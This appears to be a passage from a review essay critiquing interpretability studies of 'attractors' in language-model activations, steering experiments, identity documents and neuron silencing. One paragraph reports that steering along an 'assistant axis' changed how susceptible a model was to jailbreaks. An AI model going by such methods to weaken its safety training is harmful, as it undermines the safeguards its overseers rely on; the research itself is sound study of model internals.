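The difference is consistent but small. In an even mixture with p = 2.4, a and b are both 0.749, so the combined push has size √(0.749² + 0.749²) = 1.06, 6% more than a pure push. The difference is also evidence against a pull toward favoured content. The plateaus absorb a push along a single meaningful direction slightly less well than a push along a mixture of such directions, which fits Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's interpretation that later layers remove noise and keep the signal.

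Larger pushes did change the content. Steering Gemma toward the low end of the wealth direction produced completions about poverty, steering it along the gender direction produced feminine ones, and combining the two produced completions with both traits.

### What the fitted map proves about concept attractors

Chytas and Singh look for larger regions, one for each concept. They estimate an attractor by averaging the activations of prompts about the concept, and the best layer depends on the subject: 18 for literature, 19 for programming languages, 24 for fictional worlds and 27 for natural languages. When they converted the averages for fictional worlds back into words, "Hogwarts" and the pound sign ranked highly for Harry Potter, and "Auckland" and "NZ" ranked highly for *The Lord of the Rings*. Some of these never appeared in the prompts, so the averages contain associations as well as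 words from the prompts.

Their argument that the layers act as a contraction relies on fitting the map from V to MV + t separately for each concept. They choose M, t and the number of times the map is applied to bring the prompts' starting vectors as close as possible to the vectors found at the later layer. But such a fit succeeds for any vectors that end up close together. If M is zero and t is the average of the later vectors, the map sends every prompt to that average in one step, and the remaining error is the spread of the cluster. A good fit therefore shows only that the prompts cluster, which was already found. A better test would fit the map on some prompts, predict the later vectors of others, and compare its errors with those of this constant map.

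A contracting map also has only one fixed point, and every starting value converges to it. If that point represented Tolkien, a question about Python would converge to Tolkien too. A network that keeps many concepts apart would need a map with many basins of attraction. The map x²(3 − 2x), for example, has two.

The number of regions also depends on the texts. English formed two clusters when the sentences came from two datasets with different styles, and arithmetic problems split into clusters by number of digits. Chytas and Singh see a fractal structure in this. A simpler explanation is that activations reflect many properties of a text, and texts can cluster by any of these properties that varies across the sample.

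The applications are stronger evidence that the averages matter, because most of them change what the model writes.

| Application | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing toxicity | Subtract the average for toxic text at layer 16 | Toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7 |
| Translating code | Add the average for the target language at layer 19 | Scored above the other methods tested |
| Creating training data | Perturb the average for a sample at layer 16 | A small model trained on the data reached 69.3% accuracy, up from 64.2% with ordinary sampling |
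| Blocking questions about a fictional author | Compare activations with the author's stored average at layer 24 | Overlap with the original answers fell from 97.7 to between 0.5 and 19.5 |

The last application only detects similarity and replaces the answer with a fixed message when the similarity is high enough, so it would work equally well if the clusters did not attract nearby activations. The first two meet the requirement that moving the activations changes the content, although the toxicity method also lowered the text's overlap score from 73.2 to 61.3. None of the four applications requires the layers to be contractions, because ordinary steering with an average vector would have the same effects.

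### Why a layer isn't a step in a loop

*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) traces the idea of attractors in neural networks to John Hopfield's 1982 work on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights again and again. Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, like almost all current language models, and each of its 32 layers acts only once, so the vector has no long run in which to settle. The vectors for the questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom nearly coincide at layer 24, but if their answers start with different words, the last eight layers have to separate them again. In that case, the region at layer 24 doesn't hold the vectors in place as an attractor would.

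*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) examined the movement of vectors in four small models, two versions of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. It looked for critical directions, where the estimated movement stops, and classified 111 candidates. Nine were attractors, 11 repelled nearby vectors, and 91 were saddles, which attract from some sides and repel on others. The paper concludes that the flow is mostly transient. The largest of the four models has only 1.4 billion parameters, so the proportions could differ in Llama.

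*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that later layers change the residual stream less and less, apart from the last few. These shrinking changes don't prove that the stream is settling, because steps can keep getting smaller without their sum converging. For example, the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

Looped models are a fairer test because they pass a vector through the same layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared each pass with the 128th. In Ouro, one of the models, the change between passes kept shrinking until it was small, but it did not reach a fixed point.

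Writing text is also a loop, since the model runs once for every token. Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, followed the last layer's activations from token to token in 1,080 runs and grouped them with k-means. They present the average silhouette score of 0.517 as evidence of "attractor basins", and report that it beat a baseline with the order of the tokens shuffled. A silhouette score doesn't depend on the order of the points, so shuffling whole tokens can't change it. Unless they shuffled something else, the comparison can't show whether the activations move toward the clusters. They describe the basins as valleys in a landscape, which they acknowledge they infer from the model's behaviour and can't derive from the weights.

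### Identity documents and the assistant's character

Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, applied Chytas and Singh's approach to an assistant's identity. He tested a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that defines the character, priorities and memory of an agent called YAR. He compared the original and seven hand-written paraphrases with seven documents about other agents, including a financial analyst and a fitness coach. For each document, he averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over all the tokens, then measured the cosine distance between these averages, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way.

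The table also gives Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation.

| Layer | Distance among YAR versions | Distance from YAR to other agents | Reported d | Usual d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 1.91 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 1.89 | 4.1 |
| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 1.91 | 4.4 |

Versions of YAR are clearly closer to one another than to the other agents. The published averages and standard deviations imply an even larger effect than Vasilenko reports. Cohen's d usually divides the difference between the averages by the spread within each group, but his figures match a calculation that divides by the spread of all the distances together. That spread includes the gap between the groups, which limits d to about 2.1 here.

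This affects his conclusion that shortening the documents strengthens the effect. He reports a d of 3.09 at layer 8 for the first 512 tokens of each document, which is above the limit and so must come from a different formula. If that is the usual formula for d, shortening the documents weakens the effect, from 4.4 to 3.1 with 512 tokens and to 2.4 with 256.

The p-values, some below 10⁻²⁷, are also too small, because the test treats 84 distances as independent when all come from the same 15 documents. There are only 6,435 ways to divide 15 documents into groups of eight and seven, so a test that reassigns whole documents can't give a p-value below about 0.00016. A p-value that low would still be strong evidence of a difference.

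To test how much of the difference came from document structure, Vasilenko wrote three control documents about other agents, with the same headings, commands and length as the YAR document. At layer 24 of Llama, their average distance from YAR was 0.0182 instead of 0.0221, so shared structure accounts for about a quarter of the original gap, though he estimates 15%. In Gemma 2 9B, which gave the same main result, structure made almost no difference at that layer.

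Another control used seven paraphrases of a document about another agent, a financial analyst called Sigma. These were also much closer to one another (0.0084 at layer 24 of Llama) than to YAR (0.0285). Vasilenko therefore accepts that paraphrases of any coherent document form a cluster. YAR's cluster is slightly tighter, but its document is about four times as long, and an average over more tokens tends to vary less.

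The strongest evidence against the attractor interpretation came from the last token's activations. At layer 8, they were no more alike among versions of YAR (0.234) than between YAR and other agents (0.238), and other layers gave similar results. Vasilenko's explanation is that the last token mainly encodes what comes next in the text, but the model continues writing from that position. The document may still influence the answer, because later tokens can draw on earlier ones, but there is no sign that reading it brings the model to one region from which it then writes.

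He also tried to produce YAR's behaviour without the document, by adding the difference between the two groups' averages at layer 24. He scored answers to five questions from 0 to 5 on features such as references to memory. The average score was 1.4 without steering, 1.8 with steering at a strength of 5, and 2.0 with the full document. At a strength of 20, it fell to 0.4 and the text was incoherent. The best gain from steering was two points in total across the five questions. Both points could come from the memory criterion, which three answers met without steering and five met with it. No run used a random vector of the same length, so the result is weak evidence that the region causes the behaviour.

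According to Vasilenko's summary of *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that captures how closely a model matches its default helpful persona. Steering along this direction changed how stable the persona was and how susceptible the model was to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass its safety training.

The axis can measure how far a model has drifted from its default persona, but it doesn't show whether the model settles in a region or returns there after being pushed away. It would still be useful for studying self-play, because researchers could measure the model's position at every turn. If long self-play weakens the effect of a model's assistant training, its position should move away from the assistant end as the conversation approaches repetition or farewells. If the endings instead exaggerate the assistant's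 own character, as Alexander's explanation suggests, the position should stay near that end.

### Returning to the question under steering

Steering experiments can also test whether a model returns to a subject after being pushed away from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 38 everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated concepts. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

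In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a formula from optics.

McKenzie and colleagues call this Endogenous Steering Resistance, and count it when a model explicitly starts again and does better. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved in 3.8% (about 185). The four smaller Llama and Gemma models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses included a restart. Llama-3.3-70B improved at a similar rate (3.6%) when steered with directions computed from Wikipedia text, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder. The count leaves out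 recoveries without words like "wait".

Returning under constant steering is different from returning after a single disturbance. The map x/2 + 1 settles at 2, but adding 0.3 at every step makes it settle at 2.6. If an attractor alone caused the return, constant steering would likewise shift the point where the model settles. Here the model returns to a question that stays in the prompt throughout, so the prompt may be what brings it back.

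Two experiments support this. In the first, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the beginnings of off-topic responses. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the matching steered runs, it corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger self-correction, and steering only interferes with it.

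The second experiment used 447 responses with a successful restart to examine why the model stays on topic afterwards. Under the same steering, the model's text scored 8.7 for relevance without an on-topic passage to continue from, and 30.4 with one of matching length. The text that naturally followed the restart scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. Selection could explain some of the rest, because they chose these responses for having improved after the restart but did not require improvement in the comparison runs.

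Some evidence suggests that features inside the network contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question. Setting them to zero lowered the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to comparable random features left the success rate roughly unchanged, at 4.2%. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7% and successful ones to 14.8%.

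### Neurons for relational patterns

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) uses "archetype" in a different sense, to mean a pattern of relationships that recurs in many fields, such as the tipping point or winner takes all. These patterns are unrelated to mother goddesses or lighthouse keepers, and the model names them because the prompt asks for an "archetypal relationship pattern".

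Nordfors prompted Qwen3.8-27B to identify the pattern and the subject of short texts. He then repeated the question while silencing neurons he associates with the pattern or the subject, by setting their outputs to zero at every token. These neurons are units in the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. One text described a legislature that becomes rigid once its parties drift too far apart. The model's original answers were "jamming transition" for the pattern and political science for the subject. When he silenced the neurons he associates with tipping points, the pattern changed to "metaphorical analogy" but the subject stayed political science. When he silenced the politics neurons instead, the answers became "glass transition" and physics. Silencing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer.

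If this held generally, it would meet the requirement that changing the internal state changes the content, and would also show that the model stores patterns and subjects partly separately. But each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 of the model's 1.1 million neurons, or about 4%, and most of those neurons also serve other patterns and subjects. The paper does not describe how Nordfors built the neuron maps behind the sets. He has released the sets and the code for silencing them, so others can repeat the demonstrations but can't check how he selected the neurons.

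Nordfors used texts written for the test and reports that silencing the pattern's neurons removed the pattern from most answers but less often left the subject intact. The examples are the clearest cases, in which the pattern disappeared and the subject remained. Some of these are still debatable. For a text about why one preprint server dominates, the model first answered "network effects" and described a self-reinforcing cycle. After the silencing, it answered "self-feeding loop" and described how visibility encourages posting, which increases visibility. Nordfors counts the pattern as lost, but a reader might well say that the second answer describes the same pattern in different words.

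Nordfors also reports that 30 models from different families arrange languages, subjects and patterns at similar depths. That would fit the view that models share much of their internal organisation, but Nordfors's claim relies on the same undescribed maps.

### Linking an internal region to repeated content

None of these studies connects content that researchers found by prompting or self-play, such as a lighthouse keeper or a long goodbye, to a region in the activations that precede it. The experimenters first chose the concept (Tolkien, gender, an agent called YAR or the tipping point) and then found matching activations.

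OLMo 3 Think is a good candidate for this experiment because it writes about lighthouses and its weights are public. The activations at the end of the prompt "Write a story." are the same in every run, because random sampling starts only with the first output token. A researcher could compute a lighthouse direction d from pairs of human-written passages, then check whether these activations have a larger component along d than those for other requests and those from earlier checkpoints.

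The next step would be to remove the direction while the model writes. Subtracting the part of each activation that lies along d gives

h → h − (h·d)d

where h·d is the size of that part. If the direction carries the preference, lighthouses should become rare while Elara and the bakers remain, and removing random directions should have little effect. To test for a pull, the researcher would remove d only during the first paragraph and keep the stories that begin somewhere else, such as a bakery. If lighthouses then appeared in these stories more often than in stories by the unaltered model that happened to begin in the same way, something would be bringing the model back.

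Self-play needs a different test because only text passes from one turn to the next. Changing the activations during one turn affects the next turn only if it changes what the model writes. Two conversations that end in similar text would also be likely to have similar activations at the end, so it is more useful to measure activations earlier. With the OLMo checkpoint whose conversations with itself usually ended in plant emoji and quiet waiting, a researcher could record activations at turn 5 of several hundred conversations and train a classifier to predict the ending. A second classifier would use only text embeddings of the same turns. If the activations predicted the ending much better, the researcher could steer the model for a single turn along the direction that separates the endings, and check whether the conversations still ended the same way.
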